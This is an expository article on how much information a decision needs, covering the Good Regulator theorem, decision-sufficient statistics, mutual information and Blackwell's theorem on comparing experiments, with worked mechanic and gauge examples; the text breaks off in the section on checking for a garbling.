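# How much information a decision needs: sufficient statistics, Blackwell's comparison of experiments and the trade-off between value and bits

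## How much does a good decision need to know?

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that nothing can control a system well without being, in some sense, a model of it. They used "regulator" for anything that acts on a system to keep its outcomes steady, such as an airport control tower, a hunter aiming at a pheasant, or the centre in a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a constant temperature. They argued that regulators have to model the system, whereas designers had until then treated model-building as optional. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

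The claim is loose, because a model can hold nearly everything about a system or hardly anything. Statistics, information theory and control theory address more precisely the underlying question of how much anyone acting on a system has to know about it. Since the 1920s, statisticians have studied which summaries of data lose no relevant information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of data serves every decision at least as well as another. Information theorists measure in bits how much information a decision uses from the data, and control theorists work out what a controller has to remember.

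### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds to each state with an action A, possibly chosen at random. State and action together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby define a successful regulator as one that makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when only one outcome occurs. If a regulator randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could reduce the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only among actions that have the same outcome in a given state. This randomness doesn't reduce the entropy, and Conant and Ashby call regulators that retain it unnecessarily complex. Without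 it, the same state always leads to the same action, so the action is a deterministic function of the state. The theorem uses the word "model" to mean only this function.

A function can preserve every detail of its input or none. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that in some settings a good regulator sends every input to the same output. The original theorem's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the whole state, so the theorem would not apply to a regulator that saw only the first five bits of a ten-bit state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) removed that assumption and added conditions under which a regulator must store much more. Researchers dispute whether the original result deserves its title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that it covers only some good regulators.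 Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that its notion of a model is far too permissive.

### A machine with four states

A machine is in one of four states, numbered 0 to 3, each with probability 1/4. A mechanic must choose between two repairs. Repair A works in the even states and repair B works in the odd states. The loss is 0 for the right repair and 1 for the wrong one.

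The state S is everything about the world that affects how well an action turns out. The action, written A when it stands alone, is what the mechanic does, here one of the two repairs. The loss ℓ(s, a) measures how bad action a is in state s, so ℓ(2, repair A) = 0 and ℓ(3, repair A) = 1. Economists usually work with utility, which is loss with its sign reversed. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a loss function and, where one is needed, a prior. The prior gives each state's probability before any observation, here 1/4.

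Blackwell wrote an action as the list of its losses, one for each state. In his notation, repair A is (0, 1, 0, 1) and repair B is (1, 0, 1, 0). Weighting the first list by the prior gives the expected loss of repair A, ¼·0 + ¼·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·1 = ½. Repair B has the same expected loss, so a mechanic who knows only the prior loses ½ on average, whichever repair he chooses.

### Experiments, posteriors and statistics

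Most decision-makers see an observation X rather than the state itself. The two are linked by what Blackwell called an experiment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The term covers gauges, medical tests and witnesses as well as laboratory work. With finitely many states and observations, the rule is a table with one row for each state, and each row sums to 1. Suppose the machine has a lamp that is meant to light green in even states and red in odd ones, but shows the wrong colour one time in five.

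| State | Probability of green | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Bayes' rule combines this table with the prior to give the posterior, the probabilities of the states given the observation. State 0 and a green light occur together with probability ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2, and green lights occur half the time, so after a green light state 0 has probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The whole posterior is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The probability of an even state rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same change as in a two-state example in the QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. After a red light the posterior is (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4).

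The two posteriors average back to the prior. For state 0, ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. QuantEcon gives it as a general property of experiments that an observation moves beliefs, but the average change expected beforehand is zero.

The mechanic does best with repair A on green and repair B on red, and his expected loss is 0.2 either way. The value of an experiment is the expected utility of acting optimally on its observations. Here it is −0.2, against −0.5 without the lamp. This value depends on both the decision problem and the lamp. Suppose the machine were in an even state nine times in ten. A mechanic who always used repair A would then lose only 0.1 on average, while one who followed the lamp would lose 0.2. After a red light, the posterior probability of an even state would still be 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Repair A would therefore be best whichever light came on, and the lamp would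 be worth nothing to him, although its table of probabilities had not changed.

The mechanic may also keep less than he saw. A statistic is any function of the observation, such as the average of a set of measurements, and T stands for what he keeps. Suppose he tries the lamp three times, with independent errors, and writes down only the number of green lights. This reduces eight possible colour sequences to four possible counts. Each sequence with two greens and one red has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 in an even state and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in an odd state. There are three such sequences, so given a count of two, each has probability 1/3 whatever the state. Once he has the count, the order of the colours gives no further information about the state. Statisticians call such a statistic sufficient. R. A. Fisher introduced the term in 1922, according to the annotated reading list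 *Sufficient Statistics* (2025).

### Counting in bits

The usual measure of information is entropy, which Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study how a message chosen at one point can be reproduced at another. The entropy of the state, H(S), is the sum of p(s) × log₂(1/p(s)) over all states. The machine has four equally likely states, so its entropy is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so asking whether the state is even and whether it is above 1 is enough to identify it.

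Mutual information, I(S;X), is the average number of bits by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the state. After a green light, the posterior (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) has an entropy of about 1.72 bits, and the entropy after a red light is the same. The lamp therefore supplies I(S;X) = 2 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. TU Berlin's *Mutual Information* instead defines it as the average of the logarithm of p(s, x) / (p(s) p(x)). This ratio compares how often a state and an observation occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For the lamp, the average is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, which is also about 0.28 bits.

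The same measure applies to the mechanic's actions. If he can see the state and always makes the right repair, he chooses repairs A and B equally often, so H(A) = 1 bit. The state determines his action, so H(A|S) = 0 and I(S;A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. **Perfect repair therefore uses only 1 of the state's 2 bits.** The other bit distinguishes state 0 from state 2 and state 1 from state 3, but the same repair works for both states in each pair.

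The state, observation, memory and action form a chain, S → X → T → A, in which each variable depends only on the one before it. Information about the state can shrink along the chain but cannot grow, so I(S;A) ≤ I(S;T) ≤ I(S;X). If a mechanic inspects the machine fully, notes only whether the state is even, and then makes the right repair, his observation carries 2 bits about the state, and his note and repair carry 1 bit each. With the faulty lamp, if he notes the colour and acts on it, the observation, note and repair each carry 0.28 bits. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) applies this inequality to a regulator that meets a fair two-way challenge through a sensor, an action and a response. The response cannot carry more information about the challenge than passes through any one link in the chain.

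With these quantities, we can measure how much information about the state a successful action must carry, which Conant and Ashby's theorem leaves open. Let the outcome Z be whether the machine runs after the repair. The perfect repairer brings H(Z) to zero with 1 bit. If a repair C worked in every state, a mechanic who always used it would also bring H(Z) to zero, but his action would carry no information about the state. If each state needed its own repair, the same success would take 2 bits. The action is a deterministic function of the state in all three cases, so the theorem holds at 0, 1 and 2 bits. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* notes the same exception to its own result, where one response succeeds under every challenge. It concludes that a claim that regulation needs information has to specify the task, which seems right.

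Conant and Ashby's demand for simplicity does not fix the amount either. A mechanic who has repair C but still matches repairs A and B to the state uses no randomness, so he is among the simplest regulators, yet his action carries one bit more than the job requires. Their measure of success has another problem, because a mechanic who always makes the wrong repair also brings H(Z) to zero by reliably leaving the machine broken. The proof sets this case aside by assuming that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Conant and Ashby considered defining success by a set of good outcomes before they settled on entropy. A loss function restores the distinction between good and bad outcomes, so it distinguishes a machine that always runs from one that never does.

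### What can be left out, and at what price

To choose between repairs A and B, the mechanic needs to know only whether the state is even. Suppose he may also have to order a spare part, and that states 0 and 1 take one part while states 2 and 3 take another. If he must make his notes before he learns which job is coming, he has to record both bits. Someone who has no idea what decision will follow must keep everything that could matter to any possible decision. Statistical decision theory has exact results on what information can be discarded without loss for one decision, for a given class of decisions, and for all decisions. It also has exact results on when one experiment is better than another in each of these senses.

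The number of bits is an unreliable guide to the value of information. A second lamp that showed without error whether the state is above 1 would supply a full bit, but the mechanic's expected loss would stay at ½, because each colour would leave an even and an odd state equally likely. The faulty lamp supplies only 0.28 bits but cuts his loss to 0.2. Bits and loss have a definite relation only when the decision problem is fixed and the information can take whatever form suits that problem best. There is then a smallest number of bits that allows an expected loss of at most D. For the mechanic, that number is 0 when D is ½ and 1 when D is 0, and between these values a smaller D requires more bits.

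Information that is useless for today's decision may be useful for a later one. Knowing whether a machine is in state 0 or state 2 doesn't help the mechanic choose today's repair. But if a machine left in state 2 tends to slip into an odd state overnight, and one left in state 0 does not, he will want to know tomorrow which state he left it in. His repairs may also affect the next state, so he has to decide how much of the record of readings and repairs to keep.

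When several people share the work, it also matters who knows what, and when. One mechanic might read the lamp on the morning shift, and another might take over in the evening with no message from the first and only the state of the machine to go on. The morning repair then affects both the machine's condition and what the evening mechanic can infer from it, and the repair that is best for the machine's condition may not be the best for informing the evening mechanic.

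## What must be kept when the decision is known in advance?

Suppose the mechanic knows, before he looks at the machine, that his only decision will be between repairs A and B. He can discard any detail that would not improve that choice. A statistic T is decision-sufficient if someone who sees only T can achieve as low an expected loss as someone who sees the whole observation X. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, defines nearly the same property by requiring that at least one optimal rule for choosing actions use only T. The two definitions agree whenever best actions exist. Under either definition, whether T is sufficient depends on the decision problem. For example, parity is decision-sufficient for choosing the repair but not for ordering the spare part.

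### The merging condition

After observation x, action a has the expected loss

L(a | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) ℓ(s, a).

The optimal set of x is the set of actions with the smallest expected loss. It has more than one member if there are ties.

If the mechanic writes the same note for several observations, he has to treat them all alike, and he can do no better than to pick one action for the whole group. (Choosing at random doesn't help, because a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it.) Call the group G, and let p(x) be the probability of x. Merging the group raises his expected loss by

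minₐ Σₓ p(x) L(a | x) − Σₓ p(x) minₐ L(a | x), with both sums over the observations in G.

The first term is the loss from the best single action for the group, and the second is the loss from the best action for each member. The loss from using any one action a for the whole group exceeds the second term by the sum of p(x) × [L(a | x) − the smallest expected loss at x]. No bracket can be negative, so the sum is zero only if a is optimal for every observation in the group with p(x) > 0. **The mechanic can therefore merge observations without loss if and only if they share at least one optimal action.** A statistic is decision-sufficient when this condition holds for the observations merged under each of its values.

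Sevetlidis also proves the condition for continuous observations. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) applies it to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program may ignore a variable if one action is optimal whatever value that variable takes.

When the mechanic sees the state itself, repair A works in both even states and repair B in both odd states, so parity passes the test. If he merged states 0 and 1 instead, either repair would fail in one of them, and his expected loss would rise by ¼ × 1 = ¼. If a repair C worked in every state, he could merge all four and would need to keep nothing. The condition also explains why the faulty lamp was worthless on a machine that was even nine times in ten, since repair A was optimal after both colours.

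The same action can be best after different observations, even when they support different beliefs. After three readings of the faulty lamp, with even and odd states equally likely beforehand, the probability of an even state is 0.8 if two were green and about 0.985 if all three were. Repair A is best in both cases, so the mechanic can record the majority colour and discard the count. This would not be enough if his notes had to serve every later decision. In *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, de Heide (2026) proves that, for finite problems, only an ordinary sufficient statistic can do that.

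A merger can do harm even when it leaves one action clearly best. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1. The four combinations of readings are equally likely. The controller's utilities are as follows.

| Readings | Brake | Steer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

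Removing the second sensor merges 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. Merging 10 with 11 loses no utility. In the group of 00 and 01, braking has an average utility of 2 and steering an average of 1, so braking is the better choice. But braking is still the wrong action after 01, where it yields 2 less than the best action. Since 01 occurs a quarter of the time, expected utility falls by ½.

How much the decision-maker can merge also depends on the loss function. In an example from Sevetlidis, an event has a probability of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the observation, and the five cases are equally common. A forecaster who only has to say whether the event will happen should always say yes, so he can merge all five cases. If he has to state a probability instead, and his loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what occurred, his best report is the true probability,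 which differs in all five cases. If he merges them, the best single report is 0.75, and his average loss rises from 0.504 to 0.562.

### The coarsest statistic, and what ties do to it

The action that an optimal rule selects is a decision-sufficient statistic, because the same action is optimal for all the observations that lead to it. If every observation has a single best action, this is also the coarsest decision-sufficient statistic. Any other must distinguish observations that need different actions, so it determines the action.

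This changes when actions tie for best. Suppose the lamp sometimes stays dark, and a dark lamp leaves even and odd states equally likely. Both repairs are then optimal, so the mechanic can group "dark" with either green or red in the note. The two resulting notes are both decision-sufficient, but neither is a function of the other.

Checking observations in pairs is not enough either. For example, another machine has one of three equally likely faults, and there are three possible actions, a, b and c. Each action works against two of the faults and fails against the third, with a loss of 1 when it fails.

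| Observed fault | Optimal set |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b} |
| 2 | {b, c} |
| 3 | {a, c} |

Faults 1 and 2 share action b, faults 2 and 3 share c, and faults 1 and 3 share a. The mechanic can merge any pair without loss. But no action is in all three sets, so if he merges all three he loses 1/3 on average. He can therefore choose among three two-way groupings, and he cannot simplify any of them further.

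*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) defines sufficiency for a task much as here, by equal minimum risk, and looks for the smallest sufficient statistic, one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The three-fault example has no such statistic, because a function of each of the three groupings would have to give the same value for every fault, and a constant is not decision-sufficient.

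With ties, finding the fewest groups means finding the smallest collection of actions that includes at least one from every optimal set. Groupings with the same number of groups can also differ in bits. If the three faults had probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, merging the two rarer ones would give a note with an entropy of 1 bit, while merging the common fault with a rare one would give 0.81 bits. The mechanic could repair every fault perfectly with either note.

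Simas gets a unique answer by requiring that the note let someone recover the whole optimal set, including ties. Observations can then share a note only when their optimal sets are identical, which always gives one coarsest statistic. In the three-fault example, this rule forbids every merger, although a note with two possible values would be enough for someone who only has to act well. The stricter rule makes sense when someone else will choose among the tied actions later.

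### The picture over posteriors

The choice between repairs A and B depends only on q, the probability of an even state. Repair A has an expected loss of 1 − q and repair B has an expected loss of q. The smallest achievable expected loss is the lower of the two, which rises linearly from 0 at q = 0 to ½ at q = ½, then falls linearly back to 0 at q = 1.

When the mechanic merges two observations, his new posterior is the average of the old ones, weighted by how often each observation occurs. If both old posteriors lie on the same side of the tent, the loss at the average equals the average of the losses, so merging doesn't increase the expected loss. For example, posteriors of 0.8 and 0.985 both lie on the repair A side. The single lamp gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2, which lie on opposite sides, with a loss of 0.2 at each. Merging them gives q = ½, where the loss is ½. The increase of 0.3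 is the height of the tent above the straight line joining the two points, and it equals the lamp's value.

The same holds for any number of states. The expected loss of an action is Σₛ q(s) ℓ(s, a), which is linear in the posterior q. The minimum of these linear functions over the actions is concave, so it never lies below the straight line between two of its points. With finitely many actions, its graph is made of flat pieces, one for each action that is best somewhere. **The region under one flat piece contains the posteriors for which one action is optimal, and the decision-maker can merge any observations whose posteriors fall inside it without raising the expected loss.** Posteriors on the boundary between two regions are ties.

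In the three-fault example, the possible posteriors form a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one fault. Each action's expected loss is the probability of the fault it cannot repair, so the minimum loss is the smallest of the three probabilities. The minimum loss is zero along every edge and rises to 1/3 at the centre. Merging two corners gives a point on an edge, where the loss is still zero, while merging all three gives the centre.

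For the forecaster with logarithmic loss, each posterior has a different best action, and the minimum loss is the entropy of the posterior. The entropy curve has no straight segments, so merging any two observations with different posteriors raises his expected loss, though he may accept a small increase in return for fewer bits.

Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, use similar geometry for linear programs, where someone minimises a total cost without knowing all the individual costs. Each candidate solution is optimal in one region of possible costs, and measurements are sufficient when all the costs consistent with them lie in a single region. For example, a driver choosing the shorter of two routes can decide from the difference in their lengths, but knowing the sum may not help.

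### The condition is easier to state than to check

The merging condition has to hold for every observation that can occur, and a trial run may miss some. Simas studied a fixed digit-recognition program that reads each image as sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's answers. When Simas allowed every combination of block values, fifteen were needed. The four extra blocks matter only for inputs absent from the test, and whether such inputs will arise depends on how the program is used.

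Checking all combinations to find out which information a decision needs can also take too long, even when the decision needs very little. For utilities that a compact circuit computes from yes-or-no inputs, Simas proves that deciding whether one input is removable is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof applies to the stricter rule, which preserves the whole optimal set. Ye and colleagues use the same rule and prove that finding the smallest number of sufficient measurements for a linear program is also hard in general.

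### Behaviour and internal structure

One mechanic sees a green light, calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule, compares the expected losses and makes repair A. Another has a card that reads "green: A, red: B". Both take the same action after every observation, so the merging condition applies equally to both. It restricts how the action depends on the observation but not what either mechanic computes in between. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* likewise notes that its own theorem and the versions by Conant and Ashby and by Wentworth relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs, and require only that its internal structure be compatible with that relation.

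The condition sets a minimum for memory. If the mechanic's note is his only information about the observation, he can't use the same entry for a group of observations that don't all share an optimal action. A more detailed note is still decision-sufficient, so there is no maximum.

Sevetlidis shows this with neural networks trained to say which of two outcomes was likelier. The inputs also indicated which of ten probability levels applied, but the task did not require this. After training, Sevetlidis fitted probes, which are small models that predict a given quantity from a network's internal values. The probes fully recovered the likelier outcome from both a narrow and a wide network. They identified the exact level 21 per cent of the time in the narrow network and 37 per cent in the wide one. Guessing from the likelier outcome alone would give 20 per cent. The networks therefore held the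 same information for the task but different amounts of additional information. Sevetlidis warns that a weak probe result does not prove that information is missing, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe cannot recover. The wide network's higher result is therefore the firmer evidence.

### Is it enough to model the utility?

A forum post responding to Wentworth's version of the theorem argues that a regulator needs to model only the utility of its actions' outcomes, not the outcomes themselves or the world. A regulator can choose the policy with the highest expected utility if it knows how probable each outcome is under each policy. Outcomes affect that calculation only through their utilities, so knowing the probability of each utility value under each policy is enough. The post calls a model of these probabilities minimally sufficient.

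This is sufficient, as the post claims, but not minimal. Expected utility depends only on the average of the utility values, so the rest of their distribution is unnecessary. Even the averages contain more information than the choice requires. Repair A has an expected utility of −0.2 after two green lights out of three and about −0.015 after three. A model of utility has to distinguish these cases, but the mechanic can treat them alike when choosing a repair. The post's argument relies on a result about the smallest summary needed to *predict* utility, and choosing the best action takes less information than predicting how well it will turn out.

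Utilities matter more to someone who is still working out what to do over several steps. Jong and Stone give an example in which the same action is best in two later states, but one state gives a higher reward. A program that merges the two states can still represent the best policy, but it may fail to learn that policy. Because it can't distinguish the states, it may miss the advantage of the first step that leads to the better one and choose the other step for its larger immediate reward.

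Even then, planning does not require a full model of utility. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares several things that a planner might preserve when it merges states. Keeping the best action and its value always leads to an optimal plan, but keeping the best action alone sometimes does not. Their example is a grid world whose states have two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action under optimal play required both coordinates and the colour, while preserving the best action and its value required only the two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone required one coordinate, but a planner that kept only that coordinate found a policy that was not optimal in the full grid.

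## When is one source of information better for every decision?

The mechanic may have to buy an instrument before he knows which decisions he will face, or buy one for colleagues who have different jobs and priors. He then needs to know whether one instrument is at least as good as another for every decision anyone could make with them.

Suppose only parity matters, so the machine is either in state 1 (even) or state 2 (odd), with equal probability. Two gauges are for sale. Gauge M can point left, to the middle or right, and gauge N can point only left or right. The probabilities of their readings come from QuantEcon.

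| | M left | M middle | M right | N left | N right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Someone who observes M can reproduce N by reporting "left" and "right" unchanged and tossing a fair coin to choose between them whenever M points to the middle. They then report "left" with probability 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.75 in state 1 and 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.25 in state 2. These are N's probabilities, so N is a garbling of M, which means that N can be produced by adding noise to M's observations that does not depend on the state.

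The two gauges are equally good for guessing the state. A guess based on N is right 75 per cent of the time. M gives a correct clear reading 60 per cent of the time and points to the middle 30 per cent of the time, when a guess is right half the time, so a guess based on M is also right 75 per cent of the time. The gauges differ in value for an optional bet on state 1 that wins 1 if right and loses 4 if wrong. This bet is worth taking only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.8. That probability is only 0.75 when N points left, so someone using N always abstains and gains nothing from it. When M points left, the probability is 0.6 / 0.7, or 6/7. Someone using M bets only on that reading and gains ½ × (0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 0.1 on average.

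### Three conditions that amount to the same thing

Let E and F be experiments on the same finite set of states, each with finitely many observations. By Blackwell's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent.

1. In every decision problem, whatever the prior, the value of E is at least the value of F.
2. F is a garbling of E. There is a table g(y | x) of non-negative numbers, with rows that sum to 1, such that F(y | s) = Σₓ g(y | x) E(x | s) for every state s and every observation y of F.
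3. The posteriors from E are more spread out than those from F. For every convex function of the posterior, the average over E's observations is at least as high as the average over F's. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.)

When these conditions hold, E ranks at least as high as F in the Blackwell order. The first condition covers infinitely many decision problems, so nobody could check it case by case. The second involves only the two tables of probabilities.

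### Why a garbling is never better

The second condition implies the first because the owner of E can imitate the owner of F. He observes x, draws a made-up observation y with probability g(y | x), and does whatever the owner of F would do after y. In each state, his made-up observations have the same probabilities as F's real ones, so he takes each action with the same probability as the owner of F and has the same expected loss. Because their expected losses are equal in every state, they are equal under every prior. His best rule is at least as good as imitation, so the value of E is at least the value of F.

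### Why nothing else is always at least as good

The converse is harder to prove. If F is not a garbling of E, the proof has to produce a decision problem in which F is worth more than E. *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the full construction for finite experiments.

Give the decision-maker one action for each observation of F. If he owns E, he chooses a rule r(a | x), the probability of action a after observation x. The rule results in a table of action probabilities for each state,

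π(a | s) = Σₓ r(a | x) E(x | s).

Let R be the set of all tables he can reach this way. The owner of F can reach F's own table of probabilities by always taking the action that matches his observation. The owner of E cannot reach that table, because a rule r that produced it would be a garbling of E into F.

A table with n states and k actions is a list of nk numbers, so it is a point in a space of nk dimensions. In this space R is convex. If the owner of E can reach two tables, he can reach any mixture of them by tossing a weighted coin to decide which rule to follow. R is also bounded, since all entries lie between 0 and 1, and closed, which means that a limit of reachable tables is itself reachable. The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any point outside a closed convex set. It guarantees a flat surface with the point strictly on one side and the whole set strictly on the other.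 In numbers, there are coefficients u(s, a) and a constant b such that

Σ u(s, a) F(a | s) > b > Σ u(s, a) π(a | s) for every table π in R,

with the sums over all states and actions.

Let the coefficient u(s, a) be the utility of action a in state s, and let each of the n states have prior probability 1/n. Dividing the inequality by n then turns both sums into expected utilities. The owner of F gets an expected utility of more than b/n by matching his action to his observation, while the owner of E gets less than b/n however he chooses his action. So F is worth more than E in this decision problem, which proves the converse.

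The bet on state 1 is such a separating surface. Let N play the part of E and M the part of F, so that the three actions are "left", "middle" and "right". Let "left" have utility 1 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, and let the other two actions have utility 0. M's own table then gives a sum of 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose the owner of N takes the action "left" with probability c when N points left and d when it points right. His sum is

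(0.75c + 0.25d) − 4(0.25c + 0.75d) = −0.25c − 2.75d,

which is never above 0. Any b between 0 and 0.2 separates the two, and halving the sums gives the values of 0.1 and 0 found above.

By the theorem, if E is at least as good as F in every decision problem, the same garbling of E matches F in all of them. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this using a game in which one player gains what the other loses, following a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. The first player picks a rule for acting on F's observations, along with losses between 0 and 1. The second picks a garbling of E, whose outputs carry the same labels as F's observations. The first player's gain is the expected loss from applying the rule to the garbled E, minus the expected loss from applying it to F, with equal priors. If E is at least as good as F in every decision problem, the second player can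 answer any given rule and losses with a garbling that keeps this gain at or below zero. The game has an equilibrium, so some single garbling does this against all rules and losses. If that garbling made an observation likelier than F does in some state, the first player could get a positive gain by setting a loss of 1 for that observation in that state and 0 for all other combinations. So no observation is likelier under the garbled E than under F in any state. In each state, the probabilities sum to 1 under both, so they must be equal.

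### The theorem in terms of posteriors

When the owner of M reports "left", M pointed left in 70 per cent of cases and to the middle in the other 30. The posterior after N's "left" is therefore the weighted average of the posteriors after M's "left" and "middle", 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.75. Similarly, whenever F is a garbling of E, each posterior from F is a weighted average of posteriors from E. The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values, so the second condition implies the third.

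The third condition implies the first. In the previous section, the smallest achievable expected loss was a concave function of the posterior, so the highest achievable expected utility is a convex one. An experiment's value is the average of this convex function over the posteriors. If E has the higher average for every convex function, it has the higher value in every decision problem with that prior. The first condition also implies the third, because every convex function is a limit of maximums of finitely many linear functions, and each such maximum is the highest achievable expected utility in some decision problem.

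Blackwell's standard experiment keeps only what matters for comparing experiments. It replaces each observation with the posterior it would produce if all states were equally likely. For M, the posterior probability of state 1 is 6/7, 1/2 or 1/7, and these values occur with overall probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Blackwell proved that the standard experiment allows the same expected losses as the original in every decision problem. The original probabilities can also be recovered from it. With n states, a posterior q with overall probability m occurs in state s with probability n × q(s) × m, so M's first reading has probability 2 × 6/7 × 0.35 = 0.6 in state 1. Any distribution over posteriors that averages to equal probabilities is the standard experiment of some experiment. A lamp, a witness and a blood test can therefore all be represented as distributions over posteriors with the same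 mean, and comparing two of them means comparing how widely their distributions spread.

Although the standard experiment assumes equal priors, the ranking it gives holds for all priors. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, prove this by moving the prior into the utilities. Let p be a prior that gives every state a positive probability, let q be any other prior, and let u be a utility function. Define

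u′(s, a) = (q(s) / p(s)) × u(s, a).

Then p(s) u′(s, a) = q(s) u(s, a), so someone with prior p and utilities u′ faces the same sums as someone with prior q and utilities u. The same actions are best for both, and each experiment has the same value to both. So if E is at least as good as F for all utilities under p, it is at least as good for all utilities under q. For example, a mechanic who believes that the machine is in an even state nine times in ten acts like one with equal priors whose utilities are multiplied by 1.8 in even states and by 0.2 in odd states. The prior p must have full support, meaning that it gives every state a positive probability, because decisions under p cannot reveal how two experiments differ in a state that p rules out. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) fixes both the prior and the set of actions, and shows that varying the utilities alone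 is enough.

### A test for two states

With two states the posterior is a single number q, the probability of state 1, and the third condition reduces to comparing two curves, one for each source. The height of a source's curve at each belief t between 0 and 1 is the area from 0 to t under the distribution function of q, which gives the probability that q is at most a given value. This area equals the average of max(t − q, 0). **With two states, E ranks at least as high as F exactly when E's area is at least as large as F's at every t.** Here are three points on the curves for the two gauges.

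| t | Area for M | Area for N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Each t corresponds to decision-makers who choose between two actions and switch from one to the other at belief t. The value of an experiment to them is proportional to the area at t, apart from a linear term that is the same for all experiments. A person guessing the state switches at 0.5, where the areas are equal. The bettor switches at 0.8, where they differ by 0.02, and his stakes multiply this by 5 to give 0.1. M's curve lies above N's everywhere between 1/7 and 6/7 except at 0.5, so M is strictly better for anyone who switches at those beliefs and no worse for anyone else. The test also covers decisions with more than two actions, because any convex function of one number is approximately a linear function plus positive multiples of functions of the form max(t − q, 0).

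An equivalent test, familiar to statisticians from hypothesis testing, uses error probabilities. Each rule that uses an experiment to choose between two actions gives a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of taking the first action in state 1 and in state 2. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) draws the region these points fill, which is a polygon when there are two states. One experiment ranks at least as high as another exactly when its polygon contains the other's. M's polygon has a corner at (0.6, 0.1), for the rule that takes the first action only when M points left, and another at (0.9, 0.4), for the rule that also takes it when M points to the middle. The corner of N's polygon at (0.75, 0.25) lies on the edge of M's polygon, halfway between those two corners.

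### Who proved it

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman posed the comparison in 1949, in work that Blackwell cites as a private communication. They called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can achieve every combination of expected losses across the states that the other can. Blackwell also credits them with the convex-function condition and the area test. He took up the question at a symposium in Berkeley in the summer of 1950, and the proceedings appeared in 1951. He proved that a garbling is never more informative than its source, for any number of states, and proved the converse for two states.

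His proof for two states builds the better experiment out of the worse one by repeatedly splitting posteriors without changing their average, until the area curves coincide. For the gauges, two splits are enough. N's posterior of 3/4 splits into 6/7 and 1/2, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and its posterior of 1/4 splits into 1/7 and 1/2 with the same probabilities. Sherman pointed out to Blackwell that the two-state results for finitely many observations had already appeared, somewhat disguised, in *Inequalities*, a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Blackwell wrote in 1951 that nobody knew whether the converse held for more than two states.

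Sherman and Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited both of them, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes. Bertschinger and Rauh therefore call the result the Sherman–Stein–Blackwell theorem. Simpler proofs followed much later. The one in De Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018) also extends to information that arrives over time or reaches several people.

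### Checking for a garbling

Checking whether F is a garbling of E is a linear program whose unknowns are the entries of g. The entries must be non-negative, each row must sum to 1, and garbling E with g must give F's probabilities in every state. These constraints are all linear equations or inequalities, so standard software can solve the problem quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

The two gauges are small enough to do by hand. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the probabilities of reporting "left" after M's three readings. The requirements are

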